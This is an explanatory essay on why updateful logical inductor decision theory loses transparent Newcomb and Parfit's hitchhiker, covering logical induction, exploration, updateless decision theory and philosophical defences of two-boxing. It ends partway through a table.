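# Why updateful logical inductor decision theory fails transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker

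## What is LIDT, and what do the two problems ask of it?

Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) is a mathematical rule for how an artificial agent could choose its actions when it cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, including what its own program will do. It came out of discussions around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, shortly after researchers there published the theory of logical induction in 2016. They treated LIDT as the obvious first thing to try and a baseline for better theories to beat, and it is interesting mostly for how it fails. It fails most clearly in transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, two thought experiments about prediction that are older than LIDT.

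### The two problems

In transparent Newcomb, an agent faces two see-through boxes. The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the large one. Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the large box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the large box full. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents this version, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and credits the problem to Gary Drescher. In the original problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the large box is opaque, so the agent has to choose without knowing what the predictor did.

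The predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw that the large box was full. An agent that would take both boxes in that situation will usually find the large box empty, and the predictor's decision does not depend on what the agent does then.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers a lift into town if the agent will then withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but he reads faces extremely well and drives off alone unless he expects the agent to pay. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. Yudkowsky, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, stipulates that both parties are entirely selfish, so the agent won't pay out of honesty or gratitude. He also points out that the driver's predictions need not be nearly perfect. At these stakes, being the sort of agent that pays is worth the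 $1,000 if it raises the chance of rescue by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The payoffs line up as follows.

| What happens | Transparent Newcomb | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor expects the agent to keep the $1,000 | $1,000 (large box empty) | $0 (left in the desert) |
| The predictor expects the agent to give it up, and it does | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| The predictor expects the agent to give it up, and it does not | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

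Each entry in the right-hand column is $1,000 less than the one in the middle column, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the two choices precisely equivalent. (An agent facing an empty box could also leave the $1,000 and get nothing, but it has no reason to.) The driver is a predictor, like the woman with the boxes. In both cases, the agent already has the large benefit or can see it. The benefit is there because someone expected the agent to give up $1,000, and nobody can now make it do so.

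### Why the agent needs a theory of logical uncertainty

If the agent is a computer program, what it will do on seeing a full box is a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. The predictor forecasts this fact, but the agent does not know it while it is deliberating.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of ignorance. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a reasoner who obeys this law must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. The same goes for the output of any program, including the reasoner's own. An agent that is certain of its own action gives every other action probability zero, and an expectation conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. So the agent cannot calculate what it would get by acting differently. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive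 Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) makes the general point that assuming an agent knows all logical truths produces contradictions once its environment can contain a description of the agent, as any environment with a competent predictor does.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a way to assign probabilities to logical statements before proving or disproving them. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices. Each sentence φ in a formal language rich enough to describe computer programs has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On day n the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) for each share and will buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75%.

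A slow deductive process and a population of traders both influence these prices. The deductive process adds to a list of settled sentences, much as a community of mathematicians might by filing machine-checked proofs. The list on day n is the deductive state, D_n. A trader is a program that reads the price history each day and places orders. It must compute its strategy in time polynomial in n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

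The continuity requirement lets the market settle on prices even for sentences that refer to their own prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would leave no price at which the market could settle. If the trader's orders change smoothly with the price, then at some price between buying and selling it does neither, and the market can settle there.

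A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. More exactly, on each day n we value the trader's cash and shares in every world that is consistent, by propositional logic, with D_n. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, are bounded below but not above. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one share a day. It can lose at most what it spends before the sentence is proved, and after that it gains 50 cents a day. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

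Several properties follow from that condition. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the inductor comes to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. It learns the truth of any sequence of theorems that a program can list efficiently, often long before they are proved. The error in its beliefs about its own current prices shrinks to zero. On sentences of the form "my price today is below p", its price converges to p, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below p.

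These are long-run guarantees. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, because no finite stretch of bad prices can violate the criterion. A decision theory built on a logical inductor therefore has to address an endless series of decisions, and implies little about any single one. Garrabrant and colleagues also state that their algorithm does not make decisions.

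### From prices to actions

LIDT adds the missing step. Write A_n for the agent's action at stage n and U_n for the resulting payoff, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a small fraction of rounds, the rule is:

**At stage n, take the action a that maximises E_n[U_n | A_n = a].**

Here E_n is the inductor's expectation, calculated by averaging the prices P_n("U_n > i/n") over i = 0, 1, …, n − 1, which is a discrete version of the usual integral. The price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. The rule has the same form as evidential decision theory, the classical view that you should take the action you would be most glad to learn you had taken, but LIDT gets its probabilities from the inductor's prices.

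The exceptional rounds exist because conditional expectations can be badly wrong without anyone losing money. The standard illustration is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent that wants money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In the informal version, given in *5 and 10*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, the agent reasons that if it takes the $5, then the $5 must be the larger sum, because it always takes the larger sum, and so it should take the $5.

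Garrabrant (2017) constructs an example of this in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The payoff is U_n = A_n/10, so taking the 5 yields 0.5 and taking the 10 yields 1. The agent takes the 5 if E_n[U_n | A_n = 5] is greater than E_n[U_n | A_n = 10], and otherwise takes the 10. In this logical inductor, one trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if their condition turns out false. The trader pushes the expected payoff of the 5 to about 0.5, which is correct, and that of the 10 to about 0, although taking the 10 would yield 1. The agent therefore takes the 5. The trader's bets on the 5 come out right and its bets on the 10 lapse, so it loses nothing and does the same the next day. Traders with more accurate estimates have too little wealth to move the price, and they can't gain any by betting on the 10,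 because their bets lapse too. The agent takes the 5 forever, and the market still satisfies the logical induction criterion.

This shows that some logical inductors behave this way, not that all do. Commenters under the post correctly noted that an inductor gets this example right if it respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. But the example stands in for harder problems, where the agent cannot prove beforehand what each action would lead to. It then has to generalise from experience, and it has no experience of actions it never takes.

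The remedy is exploration. In Garrabrant's version, whenever the price of "A_n = 10" falls below a small threshold ε, the agent takes the 10, and likewise for the 5. The rich trader then loses its bets on the 10, and the agent takes the 10 on all but at most a fraction ε of occasions. Another version uses a sentence S_n that is true exactly when its own price is below ε, and the agent explores whenever S_n is true. Since the price of such a sentence settles at ε, the agent explores with roughly that frequency, and no efficient program can predict when. When it explores, it can pick the action it least expects itself to take, so that in the long run it takes each action often enough for false bets about it to fail. In both versions, every action keeps a price above zero and the conditional expectations stay defined. Oesterheld includes a similar requirement in the definition of a rational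 agent, which must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose promised rewards it receives.

Garrabrant acknowledged that an agent making many decisions may not survive if exploration occasionally makes it take a terrible action on purpose. He thought a second difficulty was worse. The agent can now take the same action either because it looked best or because the exploration clause fired. These cases can look very different to a predictor, so what the agent learns from exploring may be a poor guide to what would happen if it took the action routinely.

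That difference also separates the two versions of the theory. LIEDT, the evidential version, uses the rule above and conditions on taking the action. LICDT, which is meant to imitate causal decision theory, conditions on exploring *and* taking the action, so it evaluates each action by what happens when the agent takes it at random. "LIDT" here means LIEDT.

### Acting on what one has seen

The description so far doesn't cover the agent's observations, which cause the difficulty in both problems. The agent can see that the box is full, or that it has reached town. Abram Demski notes that LIEDT and LICDT both put observations into the deductive state D_n, using special predicates for the agent's sensory states. When the agent sees a full box, the sentence recording that fact is added to D_n and treated like a proved theorem.

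This is a sound way to form beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor conditioned on additional sentences is still a logical inductor, for the theory with those sentences added. Any problem comes from the order of events. The observation enters the deductive state and the prices adjust to it before the agent compares E_n[U_n | A_n = a] across its actions, so the comparison no longer includes worlds where the box is empty. An agent that chooses using beliefs that already include its observations is updateful.

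The alternative is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, before observing anything. An updateless agent picks the policy that does best according to its prior beliefs, then follows it whatever it sees. Wei Dai proposed this in 2009 as updateless decision theory. In Yudkowsky's account of the hitchhiker problem, the best policy assigns "pay the driver" to the observation "I am already in the city", and arriving in the city does not change that computation.

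With a 99% accurate predictor in transparent Newcomb, the policy "leave the $1,000 if the large box is full, take it if the box is empty" yields an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. "Always take both" yields 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. For the hitchhiker, the corresponding figures are $989,010 and $10,000, if the driver is equally reliable with payers and non-payers. An updateful agent never makes this comparison, because when it starts to calculate, the million is already in the box and only the $1,000 still depends on its choice.

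Choosing policies does not remove logical uncertainty, though. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises the old difficulty again for policies. If the agent's program does not implement a given policy, the statement that it does is logically false, and an agent that knows this has nothing to condition on. Dai's proposal also needs a set of earlier beliefs to choose by, and a logical inductor has no obvious candidate, since its earlier prices date from when it had both seen less and done less mathematics.

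## Why does LIDT lose both problems?

LIDT loses because it already treats the million as certain when it compares its actions. This follows from its decision rule in a few lines, although Demski's published theorems about LIDT concern other problems, including ordinary Newcomb, where the large box is covered. LIDT can also end up poor in that problem, but for a different reason.

### With a full box in view

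Imagine an endless series of transparent Newcomb problems, one for each stage n of the inductor, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Let F_n be the sentence "the large box is full at stage n". In dollars, the payoff is

**U_n = 1,000,000 · I(F_n) + 1,000 · I(A_n = both)**

where I() is 1 if the sentence inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the agent sees a full box. F_n enters the deductive state and its price approaches $1. The agent then needs the probability that the box is empty given each action. Apart from errors that shrink as n grows, this probability is at most the price of "the box is empty" divided by the price of the action. The numerator approaches zero, and exploration keeps the denominator from doing the same, so the agent becomes nearly certain that the box is full whichever action it takes. Its expectation approaches $1,000,000 for taking one box and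 $1,001,000 for taking both, so it takes both outside exploration rounds.

The predictor's 99% accuracy no longer affects the calculation. Before the agent looked, learning that it takes both boxes when the large one is full would have been very bad news, because it would mean the box was probably empty. After looking, the agent would learn only that the predictor had made one of her rare mistakes, in the agent's favour. Yudkowsky and Soares get the same two figures for an agent that follows evidential decision theory, provided it doesn't start out giving two-boxing a probability of zero. LIDT meets this condition because it explores.

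LIDT may take a while to detect the small difference between the payoffs. If we rescale the payoffs so that $1,001,000 counts as 1, then $1,000,000 counts as about 0.999. The expectation E_n is an average over n prices, and up to stage 1,000 this average is too coarse to separate the two values, so even perfect prices would produce a tie. After that, the errors in the prices still have to shrink below about a thousandth.

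Once the agent's behavior has settled, the predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves the box empty. The table shows each policy's average value next to the comparison LIDT makes.

| When the comparison takes place | Give up the $1,000 | Keep the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, before looking | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb, full box in view | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
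| Hitchhiker, before the driver decides | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| Hitchhiker, in town | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

LIDT loses even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. If her accuracy is the same whatever the agent's policy, giving up the $1,000 is the better policy whenever that accuracy is above about 50.03%. The same threshold applies to the driver.

### In town, and back in the desert

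The hitchhiker's calculation in town has the same form. The sentence "I am in town" is in the deductive state, so the agent is practically certain that it has survived whether it pays or not. Paying leads to $999,000 and refusing leads to $1,000,000, so it refuses.

But the driver decides in the desert, before the agent has refused anything, and his decision depends on what the agent believes at that point about its own later choice. Given a deductive state that includes "I am in town", the agent's program refuses to pay except when exploration makes it pay. This holds whether or not anyone ever drives the agent to town, and the inductor learns it. So in the desert, the price of "I would pay" falls to roughly the rate at which exploration would cause a payment.

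Yudkowsky calls this the agent's "helpless knowledge" of what it will do, which its face can't hide. He also lets the driver ask follow-up questions, such as whether the agent has really thought it through. Saying "yes, I'll pay" doesn't help, because the agent doesn't believe that it will pay, and would believe so only if its program did pay.

In the desert, the agent would welcome the news that it is going to pay, since payers nearly always get rescued, and it would commit to paying if it could. But unless it can bind or rewrite itself, it chooses only in town, after observing its rescue has changed how paying compares with not paying.

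A reply under Demski's *Logical Time* (2018) describes Parfit's hitchhiker over several rounds. An earlier version of the hitchhiker gets a lift and doesn't pay. The driver learns from this, and a later version dies in the desert. To be rescued after that, the hitchhiker has to show that it has learned from those events and won't change its mind during the drive. LIDT can't show this, because arriving in town does change its mind.

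### Why experience doesn't correct it

The agent loses an average of $979,010 a round, and the inductor does learn from these rounds. Before the agent looks, the price of "the large box is full" falls to about 1 cent. The inductor may well also learn that full boxes were more common during any stretch when the agent was leaving the $1,000 behind. But all of this is information about whether the box is full, which the agent no longer needs once it can see the box.

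The rule also gives no weight to later boxes. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski stresses that the agent is supposed to care only about the single instance in front of it, not the total over the series. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) criticises the whole framework for scoring each round separately. Demski makes a related point in *Logical Time* about LIDT agents playing games with one another. These agents learn from similar agents in similar situations but consider only the payoff of their one decision, which he says "paradoxically results in poorer outcomes even for that decision".

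Counting future rounds would help if the predictor relied on the agent's track record, because leaving the $1,000 today would then mean more full boxes later. It would help much less against a predictor who rereads the agent's source code each round. A hitchhiker who refuses to pay usually has no later rounds, so the experience has to come from elsewhere. Garrabrant describes exploration as supplying data on what happened when simpler versions of the agent took an action at random. An LIDT agent in town can consult plenty of such cases, and in all of them hitchhikers who had already arrived did better by keeping their money.

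The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied learners that continually estimate the value of each action in each situation and come to choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the large box is covered and holds 10 units of reward with a probability equal to the learner's own probability of taking only that box. The small box holds 5. Whatever the learner's current policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking only the large one. Yet a learner that always takes only the large box gets 10 a round, and one that always takes both gets 5.

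Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates for that policy are accurate, then the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that each action it takes is the best available given that the learner has that policy. Only two-boxing qualifies in this problem. The theorem also covers problems with several situations, so we can treat "full box in view" as one of them. Taking both boxes there always pays $1,000 more, so a learner that keeps returning to that situation can't settle on leaving the $1,000.

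These learners aren't logical inductors, so the theorem doesn't prove anything about LIDT, but the mechanism is the same. The learner finds out by trial and error what each action earns while its policy stays fixed, but the losses here come from the policy.

### When the box is covered

LIDT's trouble with ordinary Newcomb is easy to mistake for the same failure. Demski proved that LIDT comes to take both boxes there when the predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent. She puts money in the covered box in proportion to the probability she gives to one-boxing, and the agent's payoff is

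**U_n = 10 · P_n(A_n = one) − I(A_n = one)**

so the covered box is worth up to 10, and leaving the small box behind costs 1.

The agent has access to its own prices. If it sees that P_n(A_n = one) is 0.9, the box holds 9, so the agent expects 8 from taking one box and 9 from taking both. If the price is 0.1, it expects 0 and 1. Taking both looks better by 1 at every price, and exploration keeps the conditional expectations defined and accurate. The agent therefore converges to taking both except when it explores, and the covered box ends up nearly empty. An agent that reliably took one box would earn close to 9.

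This agent has not seen what is in the box, but it knows its own price, and that price already determines the contents. Learning which action it takes therefore tells it nothing more about the contents, so it loses the correlation between its action and the box. In statistical terms, the price screens off the action from the box.

Garrabrant describes how an agent could slide into this from a good starting point. It plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. At first both cooperate. Then the agent explores by defecting at random. The opponent couldn't have foreseen this and still cooperates, so the agent gains from defecting and learns to do it. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too. Throughout, the agent treats the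 opponent's prediction as independent of its own action. In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski argues that the problem arises because exploration teaches the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, whereas Newcomb's problem rewards being predictable.

LIDT takes one box if the predictor is good enough to know its action exactly, including on exploration rounds. The payoff then becomes 9 for taking one box and 0 for taking both. Whenever LIDT one-boxes while exploring, it finds a full box, so the correlation appears in its data.

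A better predictor doesn't help in the same way in the transparent problem. Suppose the predictor foresees exploration but still errs on 1% of rounds, with the original stakes. If the box is covered, LIDT expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one and usually gets the million. If the box is uncovered and the agent sees the million, the sentence saying that the box is full enters its deductive state. This removes the correlation between its choice and the box's contents, however accurate the predictor is. The agent now expects $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both, so it takes both, even though the predictor and the decision rule are unchanged.

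### Where the derivation runs out

The predictor's occasional errors matter in that example because the derivation relies on the inductor's long-run guarantees. These require that full boxes keep appearing and that the agent keeps getting evidence about both actions when they do. If the predictor has a steady 1% error rate, even a committed two-boxer sees a full box in about one round in a hundred. If her error rate fell towards zero quickly enough, a two-boxer might see only a handful of full boxes, too few for the long-run guarantees to apply. The theorem of Bell and colleagues is similarly limited to situations that the learner meets infinitely often.

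If the predictor never errs, she fills the box only when the agent will leave the $1,000, and her prediction accounts for exploration too. The agent therefore never takes both when the box is full, so LIDT has to estimate the payoff of a case it can't observe.

The outcome depends on how the agent explores. Demski worked through the version in which it takes any action whose price falls below a threshold ε. Suppose it saw full boxes infinitely often. It would take one box every time, because the predictor is never wrong, and the inductor would learn this. The price of taking both would then fall below ε, so the agent would explore by taking both. The predictor foresees that and leaves the box empty. So the agent can see only finitely many full boxes, followed by empty ones forever. It still loses the million, but now because of its exploration rule. Demski thought other ways of exploring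 did only a little better.

Suppose instead that exploration depends on something outside the market, such as late digits of π, which the predictor can compute and the agent can't. The predictor leaves the box empty whenever exploration would make the agent take both boxes. A full box is therefore a sign that the agent won't explore by taking both, and the inductor can learn this. Demski warned in *Predictable Exploration* that if an inductor can foresee exploration, its expectations for the other actions may be poor or even undefined. Seeing the full box puts the inductor in that situation.

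If the prices happen to put the value of taking both boxes below $1,000,000, the agent leaves the $1,000 and finds a full box on nearly every round. It never discovers that its estimate was wrong. The same kind of error made an agent take the $5 forever in the 5-and-10 problem, but here the error earns the agent money. If the prices instead put the value at $1,001,000, the agent would take both boxes, so it never sees a full box and never tests that estimate either.

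The second outcome looks more natural for an inductor that has learned the payoff rule and assigns probability 1 to its observations. As long as taking both boxes has positive probability, such an inductor must value that action at $1,001,000. But the logical induction criterion doesn't require that much certainty at any finite stage. When the probability of taking both boxes and the probability of a mistaken observation are both tiny, the inductor's valuation depends on their ratio, which the definition of LIDT doesn't fix.

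Adding a small error rate makes the profitable mistake unstable. Suppose the agent normally leaves the $1,000, exploration would make it take both boxes in one round in a hundred, and the predictor misses one in a hundred of those. The agent then takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000 in about one of every 10,000 rounds with a full box. These rounds eventually correct the estimate and turn the agent into a two-boxer, but that could take a very long time. *Musings on Exploration* points out that errors in a conditional estimate grow as the condition becomes rarer, because the calculation divides by a small probability. At one in 10,000, a pricing error of one part in ten million becomes an error of a thousandth, which is as large as the rescaled gap between the two payoffs. Until the prices are more accurate than that, LIDT could go either way.

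## Does losing show that an agent should be updateless?

For any decision rule, someone could design a problem that punishes it, so a loss alone proves little. The more serious objection to LIDT is that an LIDT agent would itself rather follow another rule.

An LIDT agent in the desert would commit to paying if it could. If it could rewrite its program before the driver decides, and had learned how such rounds go, it would pay up to $979,010 to stop following LIDT in this one situation. An agent that hears about the transparent boxes before looking at them would also bind itself. Because LIDT relies on evidence rather than causation, the agent would do so even if the boxes had already been filled or left empty, provided that the predictor could foresee the binding.

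An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its own decision theory when facing fair problems, meaning problems where the value of a policy depends only on the behavior it produces. LIDT fails this test. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, treat the test as a strict condition of rationality, on the grounds that a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. They prove that updateless decision theory (UDT) passes it. The proof is short for the version of UDT that picks a whole policy at once. For any policy that involves rewriting oneself, there is another that produces the same behavior without the rewriting. The two policies are equally valuable, so rewriting is never strictly better. Both of our problems are fair, since the driver and the predictor care only about what the agent would do.

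The three authors don't find this theorem very satisfying, because a single calculation makes every decision and there is no later self to trust. An earlier version of UDT chooses one action at a time, and for that version they have to assume that the agent coordinates well with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, though it would gladly rewrite itself to press green.

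The theorem also uses the agent's own prior beliefs to evaluate everything. An agent with a foolish prior would be just as reflectively stable, so reflective stability can't be all we want from a decision theory.

### A bit the predictor doesn't know

In 2017, Garrabrant made the reflective stability argument against LIDT using a problem other than transparent Newcomb or Parfit's hitchhiker. The agent again takes a 5 or a 10 and receives that amount. Before choosing, it learns a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor doesn't know b, but she is much more powerful than the agent and can work out what it would do at either value. The agent also gets a large reward if b = 1 and she predicts that it would have taken the 5 at b = 0.

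Garrabrant gives the two of them separate logical inductors. Each round's bit is the truth value of a sentence that looks like a fresh coin flip to anyone who hasn't learned it. It enters the agent's deductive state in time for the choice, and the predictor's only much later. If the reward is 100, the four policies have these payoffs:

| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
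| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the 5 at b = 0 and the 10 at b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take the 10 at b = 0 and the 5 at b = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

LIDT would do well if it had to choose before learning the bit. The predictor can foresee exploration, so the agent gets 55 on average in rounds where it explores by taking the 5. It gets 10 in rounds where it takes the 10, so it learns to take the 5.

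This fails when the agent knows the bit. At b = 0 no reward is available, so taking the 10 is better by 5. At b = 1 the reward depends on what the agent would have done at b = 0. Its present action gives no evidence about that, as long as exploration at one value of the bit is unrelated to exploration at the other, so taking the 10 is again better by 5. LIDT therefore converges to taking the 10 on almost every round and earns about 10, although the third policy would earn more whenever the reward exceeds 5.

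The problem is related to counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. Wei Dai used counterfactual mugging as the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, his original proposal for UDT. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the agent knows the coin landed heads, paying only loses it $10, so an updateful agent refuses.

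Garrabrant thinks this sort of thing happens all the time, and gives plausible deniability as an example. If you have no secret, it can still be worth behaving as you would if you had one, even if it hurts you somewhat socially, because that would make it easier to keep a secret if you ever had one. He says poker is all about this. A player who bets only on strong hands will soon get no calls, so she has to bet on some weak ones.

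An agent that hasn't yet learned b, but knows it will take the 10 either way, may want to commit to taking the 5 if b = 0. Garrabrant considers wanting such a commitment a bad sign for any decision theory, especially for our ability to understand what an agent using it would end up doing.

An updateless agent can still use evidence, but how far it should set that evidence aside depends on what the predictor takes into account. Demski and colleagues vary counterfactual mugging by giving Omega a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and letting the agent watch some practice flips. If Omega asks what the agent would do after those particular flips, the best policy is to estimate the bias and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of how the flips it saw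 landed.

### The case for taking both boxes

Many philosophers would say that LIDT makes no mistake when it refuses to pay in town or takes both boxes after seeing that the big one is full. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Wolfgang Schwarz says that taking both visible boxes is plainly right, because the contents are already there and the agent leaves with $1,000 more whatever they are. He grants that people who leave the $1,000 usually end up rich, but says decision theorists have long accepted that it is sometimes better to be irrational.

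Schwarz also questions whether leaving the $1,000 counts as doing better. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes get more, and the same is true among agents who see an empty one. Agents who leave the $1,000 do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent sees a full box. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent would count that, but he doesn't think it is the right test of a decision theory. He would compare theories across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, though he admits he can't prove that his test is better.

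Schwarz would also make agents reliable by changing what they want. An agent with enough pride refuses blackmail that a selfish agent would give in to, even if both use the same decision theory. Similarly, if breaking a promise bothered an LIDT hitchhiker more than losing $1,000, it would pay in town and the driver would pick it up. Schwarz's agents would still take both transparent boxes, but this doesn't trouble him because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

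Schwarz also answers the argument from reflective stability in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He agrees that anyone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But once bound, she carries out the plan without deciding anything, so the fact that she wanted to be bound doesn't show that an unbound person in front of the boxes should leave the money. Schwarz has acknowledged a drawback of this position. He found that an attractive form of causal decision theory can make it rational to choose a plan that is not rational to carry out.

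DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* takes this further, drawing on Brian Hedden's *Time-slice rationality*, which holds that what is rational for a person at a given moment depends on her evidence at that moment and not on her past beliefs. On this view, the hitchhiker in the desert and the hitchhiker in town are two decision-makers who happen to share values. The one in the desert may bind the one in town if possible, but intending to pay is not enough to do so.

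Joe Carlsmith asked why a hitchhiker who would willingly rig up a bomb to force himself to pay shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a story in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless. He demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to, however glad she is that you were rescued. This is a good reply to Carlsmith's question as it stands, but it leaves out the prediction that makes the hitchhiker's case hard. The driver made his decision by predicting what the hitchhiker would do, not what the mother would do.

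Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends the opposite view by comparing decision theorists to scientists testing a drug, who must choose what to vary. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one. If we vary the decision theory and let the predictor respond to each one, agents who leave the $1,000 end up with about $1,000,000. Both experiments are sound, and the dispute is over which one shows what is rational. Greene adds that evidential decision theorists succeed in the ordinary problem but not in the transparent one.

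He argues that the predictor rewards a predicted action, not irrationality, and that her rule would be the same whatever anyone thought was rational. He thinks people who judge acts by their effects should simply accept that rational agents do worse here.

Greene's argument applies especially well to LIDT. As he mentions in passing, an act has the same results whatever process selected it, so to learn how a reasoner with limited time and computing power should decide, we have to compare whole procedures. LIDT is a procedure for such a reasoner. But Greene's argument concerns the effects of *adopting* a theory, and he says it doesn't apply when the prediction came before the agent existed. If the predictor read the program and filled the boxes before anyone ran it, we would be testing whoever made the agent, though a programmer deciding what to build would still want to know the result.

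He also discusses an older theory that treats our two problems differently. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" carries out a plan if she actually made it and it looked best at the time. She pays the driver, since she made her plan in the desert. But if she first hears about the transparent boxes after the predictor has filled them, she never made a plan, and she takes both. Under Christopher Meacham's theory, agents should follow the strategy they *would* have chosen given their initial beliefs, which makes the theory close to UDT.

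Both sides may be right, with one judging policies and the other judging acts, but Demski argues against this reconciliation in *Coherent Care*. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other, as it does when the hitchhiker in the desert would pay to restrain the hitchhiker in town. He also proposes defining a decision problem as something we put a whole decision procedure into to see how it performs. By that standard, leaving the $1,000 wins on average. However, Schwarz would object that this definition already includes Greene's choice of what to vary. Demski concedes that UDT's need for a prior is a real disadvantage, since an updateful theory needs only the agent's present beliefs.

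Schwarz's case of Newcomb's Revenge shows how much can depend on that prior. A demon fills a covered box with $1,000,000 if she has found that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so habitual one-boxers get $1,000 and habitual two-boxers get $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this is no less fair than the original. One of his readers replied that people often reward those they expect to be trustworthy, and that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This is an argument about probabilities, which an updateless agent would also consider. If its prior made the Revenge clearly likelier than the original, it would take both boxes in the original. The example therefore counts against a fixed habit of one-boxing, which UDT never recommended.

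### Letting the agent rewrite itself

If LIDT would turn itself into something better, we might build LIDT and let it do so. Researchers call the agent that X would turn itself into "son of X". Garrabrant dislikes relying on such successors. They are opaque, because we have to work out what X would choose to become before we can ask how the result behaves. They are also unmotivated, because if we had good reasons to like the successor, we would probably describe it directly instead of as the son of something else.

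Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed that this makes son of X unsatisfying to think about, but he didn't see why it should stop anyone from building X. He argued that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and that we are in trouble anyway if we don't trust them.

An LIDT agent would rewrite itself while still in the desert, though, but not once it was in town, so we can rely on the rewriting only if the agent foresees the problem and has the means to act on it. LIDT also learns what actions are worth by trying them. Demski and colleagues expect that a learning agent can't find out how good a permanent change to itself is, because it won't have seen all the consequences at any finite time. If an LIDT agent explored by permanently rewriting itself, the new agent would replace it, and the original could not use what it learned.

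A temporary change avoids this difficulty. LIDT could learn to bind itself for a single ride if it had that option each time it was in the desert. Christiano's reply is good enough for that case, but it doesn't help an agent that has already seen the full box when it first hears of the predictor.

### Who gains from paying

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski distinguishes all-upside cases, where the agent making the choice is itself better off for choosing updatelessly, from mixed-upside cases, where the gains go to other possible selves that the chooser no longer believes in. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because the agent that hands over $10 knows that the coin came up heads and that it will never receive the $100.

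With a perfect predictor, a policy of leaving the $1,000 when the box is full has no downside in transparent Newcomb. Everyone who sees a full box is going to leave the $1,000, so nobody gives up $1,000 that they could have kept along with the million. The same is true of Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver predicts perfectly, because everyone he brings to town pays.

This changes if the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose that in 98 rounds out of 100 she predicts the agent correctly, in one she fills the large box regardless, and in one she leaves it empty regardless. She is then 99% accurate with either kind of agent.

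| Rounds out of 100 | Leaves the $1,000 if the box is full | Always takes both |
|---|---|---|
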